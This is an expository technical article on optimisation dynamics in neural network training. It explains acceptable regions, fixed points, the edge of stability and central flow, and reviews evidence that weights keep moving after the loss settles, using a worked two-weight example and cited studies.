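# Stability Without Convergence in Neural Network Weights: Acceptable Regions and Fixed Points

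## What it means for a network to be stable without converging

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. What it computes depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A small image classifier has hundreds of thousands of them, and a large language model has billions. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs are good. In many networks, the performance settles by the end of training while the weights keep moving through a region of settings that all work about equally well. Practitioners usually say at this point that the network has "converged", although the word suggests that the weights have stopped moving too.

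### Weights, loss and the training step

Write θ for the full list of weights. If there are d of them, θ is a point in a d-dimensional space, weight space, and training traces a path through it. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how wrong the network is on its training data. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the other way:

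θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient on all the data is expensive, and in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch of examples, a fresh one each time. Many recipes add weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, write the combined update as

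w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L_t(w)

where w is again the weights, λ the strength of the decay and L_t the loss on the batch drawn at step t.

A fixed point is a weight setting that the update leaves unchanged. For plain gradient descent, the fixed points are exactly the stationary points, where the gradient is zero. For SGD without weight decay, the gradient must be zero on every batch, not just on average. If half the batches push a weight up by 0.1 and the other half push it down by 0.1, the average gradient is zero but the weight keeps moving.

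The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is called the sharpness. An eigenvalue of zero marks a flat direction, along which a small move hardly changes the loss. Sharpness limits the learning rate η. Near a minimum, one step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. Classical convergence proofs therefore assume that the sharpness stays under 2/η, but *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) points out that real training often violates this assumption.

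### A network with two weights

Most of these ideas fit into an example small enough to work by hand. Take a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and train it on one example: the input 1 should give the output 1. With a squared error the loss is

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)²

*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) opens with this loss. The loss belongs to a wider family in which two weights enter only through their product. This family is a common test case, still used in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

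The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. That is a curve, a hyperbola with two branches, and not a point. The settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) all lie on it and all compute the same function. The second derivatives of L are b² in a, a² in b, and 2ab − 1 for the mixed term, so on the curve the Hessian is

[ b²  1 ]
[ 1  a² ]

Its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0 and its trace is a² + b², so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The eigenvector for 0 is (a, −b), which points along the curve, and the eigenvector for a² + b² is (b, a), which is perpendicular to it. Since a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2 when ab = 1, the sharpness is at least 2, with equality at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1. It is 4.25 at (2, ½), about 100 at (10, 0.1), and grows without limit farther along the curve. So two networks with identical behaviour can have very different sharpness. Gan credits Dinh and colleagues (2017) with the same observation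 for a broad class of real networks in which scaling the weights scales the output.

When the learning rate η is small, the starting point determines where on the curve training ends. Each gradient step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which is very close to 1, so a² − b² stays almost constant. The loss alone does not determine the solution, because it is the same everywhere on the curve.

### Three meanings of "converged"

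Someone who says a network has converged may mean that its weights have stopped changing, that its input-output function has stopped changing, or that its loss has stopped improving. If the weights stop changing, so does the function, and if the function stops changing, so does its error on any fixed set of data. But the error can stay constant while the function changes, and the function can stay constant while the weights change.

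Moving along the curve ab = 1 changes the weights but not the function. Large networks also allow such movements. Batch normalization, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network, makes the output independent of the overall size of the weights before it, so f(w) = f(αw) for every positive α, provided the last layer stays fixed. Li and colleagues point out that, without weight decay, the length of w can then only grow during training. Because rescaling w has no effect, the gradient is always perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras a step perpendicular to w makes w longer. This growth moves the weights permanently but does not by itself change the function.

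*Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) reports an early experiment in which performance settled while the weights kept moving. A network with 819,557 weights learned to read the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set over 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Every run reached zero error by epoch 100, but the weights did not stop there. This result is suggestive rather than conclusive. A classifier can keep gaining confidence after its last mistake, so zero error does not mean that the loss has stopped falling. Training also included weight decay and dropout (the random switching-off of units), both of which keep pushing the weights. Lipton acknowledges that on harder data, where a network cannot get its loss close to zero, the weights may reach a critical point after all.

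*GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) reports a stricter case. In a small regression problem, the loss stayed the same to the last printed digit for 1,000 steps while the total size of the weights jumped between two bands. The paper states that this effect is not numerical, but the bands are only about 10⁻¹⁴ apart, which is hard to distinguish from rounding error.

The loss can also stay constant while the function changes. For example, a classifier may correct one mistake and make another that adds the same amount to the loss. The training loss also places no constraint on the classifier's outputs for inputs outside the training data.

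Li and colleagues also use "equilibrium" in function space in a statistical sense, to mean that the distribution of outputs over many training runs has stopped changing. They trained a small network on MNIST 500 times under each of several schedules, and for each test image compared how often the runs predicted each class. The distributions became more similar as the comparison included more runs. A single network in such an equilibrium may still change its predictions from step to step.

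Analyses of how networks perform on new data typically assume that the weights reach a fixed point, as Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) observe in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*. They note that weights under SGD often oscillate indefinitely, and that in some large networks the gradient norm stays clearly above zero after the loss has flattened.

### The acceptable region

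If the weights need not stop, a natural replacement for "the solution" is the set of all settings that are good enough. Choose a threshold c and define the acceptable region as

{θ : L(θ) ≤ c}

Mathematicians call this region a sublevel set. In the two-weight example with c = 0.005, it consists of all points where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which form a band around the solution curve. The distance from the curve to the edge of the band is about 0.1/√(a² + b²), or 0.07 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1). The band gets thinner as the sharpness rises but never closes, and its total area is infinite. Any statement about the size of an acceptable region therefore needs to specify what is being measured and over what range of weights.

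A behavioural version replaces the loss with the distance from a reference network θ₀:

{θ : D(θ, θ₀) ≤ ε}

Here D is the average difference between the two networks' outputs over a chosen set of inputs. The behavioural region depends on that choice, because a network that matches the reference on one set can differ from it on another. In the two-weight example, using (1, 1) as the reference, the input 1 and ε = 0.1 gives the same band as before. In general, though, the behavioural region differs from the region of low loss. A network that learns a new skill may leave the behavioural region defined by its earlier weights while staying in the region of low loss.

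### Stability and viability

Dynamical systems theory, which studies the effect of applying the same update repeatedly, defines several kinds of stability. A trajectory is bounded if it never leaves some ball of finite radius. A fixed point is Lyapunov stable if trajectories stay as close to it as one likes, forever, provided they start close enough. It is asymptotically stable if those trajectories also converge to it. A set is invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside.

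Flat directions rule out asymptotic stability. If the two-weight network is moved from (1, 1) along the curve to (1.1, 0.909), it stays there because the gradient is zero at the new point too. If it is pushed off the curve and the learning rate is small, it returns to the curve, but in general not to (1, 1). The solution is therefore Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) describes the same possibility in trained networks, where a perturbed copy should settle at some distance from the original if the minima form high-dimensional surfaces. In its experiments, the distances did not shrink to zero late in training, though the paper notes that slow progress near a saddle point (a stationary point with both upward and downward directions) could produce the same result.

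Theorems about stability often do not cover this situation. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) assumes that the equilibrium is isolated. Josz and Lai (2022), in *Lyapunov stability of the subgradient method with constant step size*, prove that a stable point must be a local minimum and that a strict local minimum, one lower than all nearby points, is stable for small enough steps. No solution on the curve ab = 1 is a strict minimum, because neighbouring points on the curve have the same loss. Stability can instead be determined from the factor 1 − ηh. A solution is stable if a² + b² is below 2/η and unstable if it is above. When η exceeds 1, even the flattest solutions are unstable, and Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar show that gradient descent then fails to converge from almost every starting point.

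One can also prove that the weights converge to a set without proving that they converge to any particular point in it. *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization* (2019) gives such a proof and notes that it does not establish a limit for the weights.

The notion closest to "a region in which the network keeps working" comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed for systems that must stay within limits but need not optimise anything. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) applies it to problems including aircraft landing and renewable resources. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of states from which a system can be kept within its constraints forever. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2018) defines the kernel for discrete steps. A state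 x changes to f(x, u), where u is a control chosen at each step, and x belongs to the kernel if some endless sequence of choices keeps every later state acceptable. The kernel is usually strictly smaller than the acceptable set because, as *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) explains for walking and running machines, a system can avoid failure on the next step and still be bound to fail later.

In the two-weight network with c = 0.005 and η fixed at 0.4, training that starts at a = 3, b = 0.34 begins very near the solution curve, with a loss of 0.0002. The sharpness there is about 9, above the limit 2/η = 5. The first step raises the loss to 0.0014, which is still acceptable, but the second raises it to 0.0097, outside the acceptable region. With η = 0.1, training from the same point moves onto the curve and stays there. Whether the point is viable therefore depends on what the trainer may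 adjust. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with ducklings on a river. They are safe in the nest without doing anything, but on the water around it they are safe only as long as they swim against the current. The point (3, 0.34) is like the water, because training leaves the acceptable region if η stays at 0.4.

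Applying viability theory to neural networks raises three problems. If the trainer can stop training by setting η to zero, every acceptable point is trivially viable, so the viability kernel is informative only where training must continue. SGD also draws its batches at random, so one would want the invariance kernel, the smaller set of states from which training stays acceptable under every possible sequence of batches. Finally, computing either kernel is infeasible for a real network. The standard algorithm for viability kernels lays a grid over the state space, and Kittel and colleagues use it on a model with three variables.

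Two papers develop related mathematics. In *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, Aubin and Lesne start from the set of states where a landscape function V is at most y, which is the same construction as the acceptable region. They classify the states in this set by how long a trajectory of limited speed can stay below y before it reaches the boundary. *A Framework for Provably Stable and Consistent Training of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2023) applies a theorem from viability theory to training and shows that if the weights converge, they converge to an equilibrium, where the average gradient is zero. The theorem does not establish whether they converge.

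"Viable volume" means the size of the region in which a network keeps working, and "frozen point" means weights at rest. Both are descriptive labels, not standard terms in machine learning. The closest established terms are "sublevel set" and "stationary point", but neither requires the network to remain acceptable after further steps, as "viable" does.

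## Evidence that weights keep moving after the loss settles

If the loss has stopped falling because the weights have reached a minimum or another stationary point, the gradient over the whole training set should be close to zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured this gradient in two large networks in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* and found that it stayed well above zero.

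### ImageNet and WikiText-103

They first trained ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, on the ImageNet data set of photographs. They used the standard 90-epoch schedule, in which the learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten every 30 epochs. They tracked the training loss, the norm (length) of the full gradient, and the noise, meaning the typical distance between the gradient on a single example and the full gradient. The loss flattened out within each 30-epoch stage, but the gradient norm stayed roughly constant and the noise grew over the course of training.

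When the experiment was repeated at constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the gradient norm did not approach zero in any run. It was larger at the smaller rates, ranging from roughly 0.4 to 0.5 at 0.1 and from roughly 0.5 to 2 at 0.001. The noise was about four times as large at 0.001 as at 0.1. The larger gradient norm is surprising because one would expect smaller steps to bring the weights closer to the bottom of the loss, but the sharpness was also higher at small rates, which fits a pattern known as the edge of stability.

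The second network was Transformer-XL, a language model trained on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 data set. Zhang and colleagues cut it from six attention layers to four and otherwise kept the official training code. They ran it with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly from 0.00025, and with constant rates of 0.00005, 0.0001 and 0.00025. The loss again settled while the gradient stayed nonzero, and the effect was even more pronounced than in the first network.

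A nonzero gradient moves the weights only while the learning rate is above zero. A schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero stops the weights wherever they are, which may not be a stationary point.

### Three other explanations

The weights may have failed to reach a stationary point because the steps were too large or the training too short. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, the loss was still falling at epoch 90, so Zhang and colleagues extended the run at 0.01 to epoch 300, but not the one at 0.001. In the extended run, they saw no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm had not come down. A much longer run at a much smaller rate might still reach a stationary point, though the trend across the three rates suggests otherwise.

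The Transformer-XL result shows that the effect is not confined to ResNets on ImageNet, or to image classifiers in general. It might still be peculiar to networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A ReLU's slope jumps at zero, and at such a kink the gradient can stay large on both sides of a minimum, as it does for the function |x|. Zhang and colleagues count Transformer-XL as differentiable and conclude that kinks are not the cause, but the standard code for that model contains ReLUs too. Their run on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, is better evidence that kinks are not the cause, because that network was also a ResNet and its gradient did go to zero.

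The last possibility is estimation error. Computing the gradient on all of ImageNet is expensive, so they estimated it from a sample of m images. Such an estimate is too large on average, because the sampling noise adds to its length:

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖∇L‖² + σ²/m

where ĝ is the estimate and σ² the variance of the gradient across examples. If the true gradient were zero, a sample four times as large would halve the estimate. Instead the estimate levelled off. It was 2.68 on the smallest sample and then 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70 on the three largest. For the main experiments they used about 160,000 images for ImageNet and 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for WikiText-103. Error of this kind is therefore too small to explain the result.

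### How the loss can stand still on a slope

If the gradient is not zero, a small enough step downhill must lower the loss, so it may seem odd that the loss stops falling. The explanation is that the steps are not that small. To second order, one SGD step changes the loss on average by

−η‖∇L‖² + ½η² E[gᵀHg]

where g is the gradient on the batch and H the Hessian. The first term is the gain from going downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting and of noise in directions where the loss curves upwards. The loss stays level when the two cancel, although neither is zero. Zhang and colleagues derive a version of this balance for a steady state. They also prove that, unless such a state consists only of stationary points, a single step at a small enough learning rate lowers the expected loss. This fits the sudden drops in loss when the standard schedule cuts the rate, but the proof covers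 only the first step after the cut.

They illustrate the idea with a function of two weights:

f(θ₁, θ₂) = 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂

One of its minima lies at θ₁ = −π/2, θ₂ = π/2, where f = −100 and the curvature is 100 in every direction. The stability threshold 2/h is therefore 0.02. The dynamics become simple if one adds together the two weights' displacements from this minimum. Call the sum u. A little trigonometry shows that each gradient step replaces u with

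u − 100η sin u

and that the difference between the two displacements follows the same rule.

At a learning rate of η = 0.01, a start at u = 1 gives 0.159, then 0.0007, then a number below 10⁻¹⁰, so the weights converge within a few steps. At η = 0.04, they don't converge even from a start very close to the minimum. From u = 0.01, the sequence is −0.03, 0.09, −0.27, 0.80, −2.06, 1.47, and u then keeps jumping within the range −2.56 to 2.56. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation at this rate, the weights jumped among a few points for the last 500 of 2,000 steps. The loss and the gradient norm jumped with them, but their running averages levelled off, with the average gradient norm settling above zero.

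The ImageNet loss curves also look settled partly because each point is an average over time. Training software usually reports the average of the batch losses over an epoch, during which the weights are changing. Zhang and colleagues compared this average with the loss of each epoch's final weights on all the batches, and the second curve was much rougher.

### The invariant-measure theorem

This observation led them to look for convergence in the distribution of the weights instead of the weights themselves. A distribution over weight settings is called an invariant measure if drawing a setting from it and applying one SGD update gives a result with the same distribution. For an actual run, the natural candidate is the distribution that gives equal probability to each of the first n weight settings. The main theorem is that the expected change in loss from one more update, averaged over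 this distribution, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a constant.

The core of the proof is a sum of the changes in loss over n steps, in which everything cancels except the first and last values. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, the average change per step is at most M/n. The random choice of batches adds a term of order 1/√n. The argument works for any bounded quantity and any update rule, so the hard part is showing that the loss stays bounded.

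Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes a classifier with the cross-entropy loss (defined below), weight decay of strength λ, a learning rate of at most 1/λ, and activation functions that pass through zero and have bounded slope. Unlike most convergence proofs, it does not assume that the loss surface is smooth or that the network fits its data. For networks without batch normalization, the theorem also requires starting weights so small that the pull of weight decay is at least as strong as the gradient. This condition keeps the weights bounded, but in a network of three or more layers that starts strictly below the limit, it also makes the bound on the layers shrink at every step, all the way to zero. This version of the theorem therefore covers little more than networks whose weights decay to a stationary point, which is not the behaviour that needs explaining.

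The version for networks with batch normalization in the last layer is more useful. It restricts only that layer's scale parameter, which must start below 2√m/λ, where m is now the batch size. With 256 examples per batch and λ = 0.0001, the limit is 320,000, so practically any network qualifies. The guaranteed ceiling on the loss is correspondingly loose, at over ten million, which makes the resulting bound on the average change in loss uninformative for runs of realistic length. In practice the loss stays far lower. If it stays below 10 for a million steps, the cancellation argument limits its average change to at most 0.00001 per step.

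The theorem does not determine how low the loss is when it stops changing. It also does not prove that the average loss converges, since a quantity can change ever more slowly without approaching a limit. Zhang and colleagues cite a counterexample by the mathematician Jean-Christophe Yoccoz, a continuous update on a bounded set under which the running average of a smooth function has no limit. They prove that if the updates stay within a bounded set, the distributions from some sequence of ever longer runs approach an invariant one. Neither this result nor the counterexample relies on the update being gradient descent, and they leave open whether real training can behave as badly as Yoccoz's example.

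Chandramoorthy and colleagues note that one cannot generally expect a unique invariant distribution, so two runs from different starting points may have different long-run averages. But in their analysis they assume that the long-run average of the loss does not depend on the starting point, reasoning that the loss depends only on the function the network computes.

### Networks that fit all their training data

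Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The gradient norm went to zero, as they had expected. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on an example is proportional to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones, so if the network can fit every training example with near certainty, the gradient vanishes on every batch. ResNet-101 did not fit ImageNet that well, and Transformer-XL did not fit its text that well either. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept that theories of convergence to stationary points may hold for small networks that overfit their data.

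Weights can keep moving even as the gradient approaches zero. Take a classifier with a single weight w and a single training example, with the loss log(1 + e⁻ʷ). The slope is −1/(1 + eʷ), which approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it. With a learning rate of 1, w is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and about 13.8 after a million. It grows without limit, though on a plot it would look as if it had converged.

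Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove this for linear classifiers in general. Data are linearly separable if some weight vector w* classifies every example correctly. From any point, a small move in the direction of w* makes the classifier more confident in the right answer on every example at once, and so lowers the loss. The gradient is therefore not zero anywhere, and the loss has no minimum at any finite distance. For a small enough learning rate they show that

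w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The weights grow without bound while their direction settles. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so the classifier can go on changing long after its loss has become tiny.

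The theorem applies to a deep network only in special cases, for example when training adjusts a single layer and the ReLUs have stopped switching on and off. Soudry and colleagues did find the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained in full on CIFAR-10 without weight decay:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
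| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation columns show results on images the network did not train on. The loss on these images more than doubled even as the error rate fell, because larger weights also make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

Weight decay stops this growth because its pull gets stronger as the weights get larger. It can also remove stationary points. With batch normalization, the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to the weights feeding into it, while weight decay pulls them straight toward zero, so the two cannot cancel. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that the loss with weight decay included has no stationary point unless these weights are zero. Practical implementations add a small constant to avoid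 dividing by zero, which creates stationary points, but they are so sharp that gradient descent cannot settle at them with ordinary learning rates.

These results help interpret two smaller studies by Lipton. In the first, the weights of a network for handwritten digits kept moving after it had reached zero error. Two directions accounted for 81.39% of the variance along the path through weight space, and ten directions for 95.63%. A long random walk in a space of many dimensions gives nearly the same figures, about 76% and 94%, so these percentages can't be used to distinguish purposeful drift along a few directions from random diffusion. In the second, Lipton copied a network five times after ten epochs, when its training error was about 1%, and trained each copy on the same data in a different order. The copies moved apart and finished at roughly equal distances from one another, so changing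 the order of the data was enough to change where a partly trained network ended up.

*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* removes that source of randomness by using the full data set at every step. The study trained a network of 83 weights on the Iris data, which are measurements of 150 flowers, and compared each run with copies whose starting weights differed by at most 10⁻⁸. At a learning rate of 0.01 the loss fell smoothly, yet the copies slowly drifted apart, even when the initial difference was made smaller. The study rejects a simple version of the idea that the weights drift randomly along flat directions, because the weights that had travelled farthest in total had also ended up farthest from where they began. It suggests instead that cross-entropy keeps making the weights larger after the network has learned the classes, as Soudry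 and colleagues describe.

At a learning rate of 1, the network still learned, but the distance between copies at first grew exponentially, by a factor of about e^0.33, or 1.4, per step. At that pace, a difference of 10⁻⁸ grows to 1 in under 60 steps. This sensitivity to starting conditions is the defining feature of chaos. The growth estimate excludes about a tenth of the starting points, where growth was too slow or not clearly exponential. Later in these runs, the distances often oscillated with a short period. At a learning rate of 5, the loss alternated between near-regular and irregular phases, and the network learned almost nothing. A network of about 50,000 weights trained on MNIST also showed early exponential divergence, but the evidence as a whole comes from small networks.

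### Late in language-model training

Developers of language models routinely log the gradient norm of single batches. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, points out that noise dominates this number when a model passes only once or a few times through a large data set, so we should not expect it to approach zero even near a minimum. In a model with 120 million weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, it more than doubled towards the end. Defazio traces the rise to weight decay and normalization, which together hold the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm near √(2λ/η), where λ is the weight decay coefficient and η is the learning rate. The ratio therefore rises when the schedule lowers η. A corrected form of weight decay removed most of the increase and also gave a lower loss. *Manacá-1B* (2026), on a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, reports a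 batch gradient norm that stayed near 0.10 for most of training while the loss curves flattened, which is compatible with both views of training.

Measurements of the weights themselves are more informative. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) compares saved versions of Pythia-160m, an openly released language model, with its final version. When training was 56% complete, the typical cosine similarity to the final weights was between about 0.80 and 0.94, depending on the type of weight matrix, so a typical matrix still had to turn by about 20 to 37 degrees. But the model was still learning at that stage, so some of this movement must have been useful.

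*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) tries to separate useful movement from noise. The method takes the change in weights between two checkpoints, estimates how strongly a move in that direction affects the model's next-token predictions, and divides this by the effect of a random move of the same size. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the weights moved by 10% to 92% of their norm over stretches of 30,000 to a million pretraining steps. On ordinary prose, the ratio for these stretches was between 0.6 and 1.5, so the movement affected predictions about as much as a random move would. For stretches of 814 steps, the ratio was between 3.9 and 15. The ratio was also lower over longer stretches in Pythia-1.4B, falling from 5.0 over the last 1,000 steps to 0.65 over the last 43,000.

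Shiromani explains this with a model in which the weights fluctuate around a minimum and batch noise gradually spreads them evenly in all directions. The model does not fit the results on mathematics and code, where the ratio for the long stretches reached 25. Shiromani attributes this to a steady drift that the model leaves out. The longest stretches also include part of early training, when the loss was still falling. The study therefore shows that, on prose, much of the movement looks like noise, but it does not show that the loss had settled throughout.

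The clearest recent case of weights moving while the loss stays nearly flat comes from an image generator with 675 million weights. In *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it at a constant learning rate and measured it between steps 400,000 and 405,000. The weights moved a distance of about 68 every thousand steps, with almost no slowdown. That is about 0.0026 per weight. A weight taking full-sized steps in one direction would have moved 0.1, so the steps must have been much smaller or have largely cancelled out. Over the 5,000 steps, the loss fell only from 0.43738 to 0.43723. This loss was measured on a running average of the weights, which itself moved about 12.7 per thousand steps. When Hu and colleagues instead lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its value over 40,000 steps, the weights afterwards moved only about 0.85 per thousand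 steps.

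## Steady states made of oscillation and rotation

Two mechanisms can keep a network's weights moving indefinitely while training looks settled. One is oscillation, in which the weights bounce back and forth along directions where the loss is too steep for the learning rate. The other is rotation, in which gradient steps lengthen a weight vector and weight decay shortens it, so its length stabilizes while its direction keeps changing.

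### How oscillation limits the sharpness

For a loss with one weight x and constant curvature S, L(x) = ½Sx², each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. So x approaches zero only if S is below 2/η, which is 200 when η = 0.01. With S = 190 the factor is −0.9, and x changes sign at every step while it shrinks. With S = 210 the factor is −1.1, and x grows to about 117 times its original size in fifty steps.

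On this loss x would grow forever, but in neural networks it usually doesn't. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical run of a vision transformer (an image classifier built from attention layers) trained on part of CIFAR-10, using all of that data at every step and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose as the loss fell, a tendency called progressive sharpening that still lacks a theoretical explanation. After the sharpness passed 200, at about step 2,900, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, more widely each time, and the loss went up. But the sharpness soon dropped back below 200, the oscillation died down, and the sharpness began to rise again. A 2021 study led by Cohen named this regime the edge of stability.

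A quadratic approximation of the loss can't explain the drop, because its curvature never changes. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) found the explanation one term further along the Taylor expansion. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the steepest direction, and x now the displacement along u. Then

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The term ∇L(w̄) produces ordinary descent, and the term xSu, which changes sign with x, produces the bouncing. The last term is the gradient of the sharpness multiplied by ½x², so every step on the loss also moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sharpness. Since x² is positive on both sides of the valley, these small movements add up while the bounces cancel.

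This closes the cycle. While S is above 2/η, the oscillation grows. Its effect on the sharpness depends on x², so it is negligible at first and then quickly becomes strong enough to push S below 2/η. The oscillation shrinks, the effect fades, and descent raises the sharpness again. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, write the cycle as a pair of equations of the type ecologists use for predators and prey. With A for the amplitude of the oscillation and one unit of time per step, they amount to

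dA/dt = (ηS − 2)A

dS/dt = η(α − ½βA²)

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly descent raises the sharpness S, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly oscillation lowers it. Over a full cycle, S averages 2/η and the squared size of the oscillation, A², averages 2α/β, so both have definite long-run averages even though the weights keep moving.

These equations describe a single steep direction. In the vision transformer, a second eigenvalue of the Hessian reached the threshold around step 3,600, and Cohen and colleagues describe the dynamics with several such directions as complex and often chaotic. The drop in sharpness also does not always come in time to prevent divergence. In *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent*, networks with tanh or ReLU units did not diverge when trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 2/30, but the same architecture without these nonlinear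 units did.

### The two-weight network at η = 0.5

In the two-weight network, whose loss is ½(ab − 1)², the sharpness on the solution curve ab = 1 is a² + b². At η = 0.5 the threshold 2/η is 4, so only solutions with a² + b² < 4 are stable under gradient descent. The point (1, 1) is stable, with sharpness 2, but (2, ½) is not, because its sharpness is 4.25. A run that starts exactly at (2, ½) stays there because the gradient is zero, but any small displacement off the curve grows. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* proves more generally that, under mild conditions, gradient descent converges to stationary points sharper than 2/η only from a set of starting points of measure zero.

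If training starts at a = 2, b = 0.6, very small steps would keep a² − b² at 3.64 and end at a solution with sharpness √(3.64² + 4), or about 4.15. With η = 0.5, the product ab oscillates, taking the values 1.2, 0.776, 1.225, 0.754, 1.235, 0.752 and so on. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − ¼(ab − 1)². This factor is below 1 on either side of the curve, so every step makes the two weights slightly more equal and moves them toward flatter solutions. After four steps a² − b² is 3.46, and the sharpness of the corresponding solution is just below 4. The oscillation then dies out and the weights settle near (1.85, 0.54), where the sharpness is about 3.7.

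The oscillation ends here because nothing raises the sharpness again. In a network with progressive sharpening, α stays positive, so the oscillation has to continue to offset it.

Some losses allow a permanent oscillation even without progressive sharpening. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, their earlier paper, analyse a valley that becomes less steep away from the bottom:

L(w) = ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴

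A weight can jump between w and −w forever if w² = (S − 2/η)/Q. With η = 0.01, S = 210 and Q = 1,000, this gives w = ±0.1. At 0.1 the gradient is 20, so the weight moves by 0.2 to −0.1, and the next step returns it to 0.1. The loss is the same at both points, so a plot of loss against training steps would be flat even though the gradient's magnitude stays at 20. Giving each point a probability of one half produces about the simplest invariant measure that is not concentrated at a fixed point.

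### Central flow and Rod Flow

Cohen and colleagues do not try to predict each bounce, only the average path. Averaged over the oscillation, the term xSu disappears and x² becomes a variance σ². The centre of the oscillation then follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

which they call the central flow. To determine σ² they impose what experiments show, that the sharpness does not keep rising past 2/η. The only value that holds it level is σ² = 2α/β, the same as the average over a cycle. If no eigenvalue has reached the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps. If several have, a covariance matrix takes the place of σ², with one dimension for each unstable direction.

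The central flow goes downhill until it meets the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and then slides along that boundary. A larger learning rate η therefore both speeds up training and confines it to a smaller, flatter part of weight space.

The central flow also separates the average training loss into two parts:

average loss ≈ L(w) + σ²/η

Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss at the centre, L(w), never increases along the flow. The rest of the measured loss comes from bouncing between the valley walls, so the measured loss can go up and down from step to step and still fall in the long run. A network at the edge of stability may therefore still be learning, because the centre of the oscillation can keep moving after the curvature has reached a steady value.

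The gradient norm is a poor measure of that travel. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, an oscillation with an amplitude of 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the loss but produces a gradient of 2, which reverses at the next step. Some of the gradient that Zhang and colleagues measured on ImageNet after the loss had flattened may come from such oscillation, although they trained with small batches, where noise also matters.

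In the vision transformer run, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow moved steadily away from it. The predicted σ² matched the smoothed size of the oscillation, and the predicted loss matched the smoothed loss curve. Cohen and colleagues obtained similar matches on other architectures and at several learning rates. The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the method is these matches. Its accuracy falls as the learning rate grows. Large spikes and the neglected higher-order terms also reduce it, more often with cross-entropy loss than with squared error. The theory covers only full-batch training, whereas practical training nearly always uses small batches.

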